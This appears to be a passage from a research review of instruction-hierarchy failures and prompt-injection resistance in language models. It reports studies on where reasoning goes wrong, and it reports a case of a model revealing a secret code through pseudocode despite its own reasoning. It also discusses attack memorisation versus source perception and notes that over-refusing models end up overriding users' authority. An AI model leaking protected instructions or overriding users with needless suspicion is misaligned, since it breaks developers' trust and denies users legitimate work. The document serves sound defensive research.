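Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied which step goes wrong when models that write out their reasoning fail. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and write a reply that follows that decision. They took conflicts from IHEval and placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's. When a reply broke the higher-ranked instruction, a language model read the reasoning and recorded the first step that went wrong.

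With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen3.6-35B's failures on formatting rules came from choosing the wrong instruction. As the conversation grew longer, it more often failed to mention the system's instruction at all. Gemma 4 31B showed the same shift but failed less often. In conflicts over secrets and access, Qwen still tended to choose the wrong instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in these conflicts, it usually reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply. In one such case, the model was asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. It reasoned that the secret code must not appear, then included the code in the pseudocode.

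Written reasoning may not reflect everything that happens inside a model, so Kariyappa and Suh treat it as incomplete evidence. In a separate test that doesn't rely on it, they told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English and later asked it to rewrite a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

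So Gemma could apply the ranking when asked about it, but didn't while answering. Having models check their drafts and rewrite them where necessary cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% in three models, and lengthened the typical response time by 48%. This took no retraining, so at least some failures happen because the model doesn't use an ability it already has.

### Recognising attacks or perceiving the source

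Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by memorising attacks. Their role probes suggest that style can outweigh tags inside a model, and attackers who adapt still beat models that have excellent benchmark scores. They add that memorising has a drawback even when it works. A model that screens for suspicious uploads has to treat every upload request as suspect, including the user's own, so the model's judgement about what is dangerous starts to replace the user's authority. This account fits the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that refused regardless of source, and IH-Benchmark's finding that resistance to injections in tool output depends heavily on the request they contain.

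Some results suggest that training can change how models weigh sources. Wallace and colleagues' model improved on attacks left out of its training, and GPT-5-Mini improved on unfamiliar tasks. This generalisation is limited evidence, because a new attack can share wording and aims with old ones. ASIDE provides better evidence, since its models saw no attacks in training and became more vulnerable when the researchers changed only the source mark. The gpt-oss models also responded more strongly to a real developer message than to labelled user text, which suggests some sensitivity to source.

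Wang and colleagues' experiments point to a third possibility besides memorising attacks and distinguishing sources. Their Llama model had no attacks to memorise, but it still learned to rely on task type and position instead of role. Ruling out memorisation would therefore not establish that a model distinguishes sources.

A decisive test would put identical text in different roles, keep its position and the task the same, and include two cases for which the explanations predict different behaviour:

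| Text | If the model recognises attacks | If the model perceives the source |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate instruction from the developer, worded like an attack | Refuses it | Follows it |
| An ordinary, harmless instruction in an email the model should only translate | Follows it | Translates it |

Researchers would have to run the test before and after hierarchy training to see whether the training widens the gap between sources. The gap shrank in Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, which resembles the first row. It grew on ASIDE's separation score, which resembles the second row, but ASIDE changes the embeddings, which ordinary hierarchy training does not do. Guo and colleagues' permitted requests are also close to the first row, but they changed what the higher-ranked instruction allowed rather than who gave it, so a model could pass by following the rule's wording regardless of its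 source.

A model's replies don't always show whether it recognised a source, because it can recognise the source and still disregard the ranking, as Gemma did. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to evaluate defences. If training teaches a model to recognise sources, the probe should rate a request inside a web page as less like the user's text than it did before training. If attacks fail more often but the probe's ratings stay the same, the model has probably learned to resist them in some other way.
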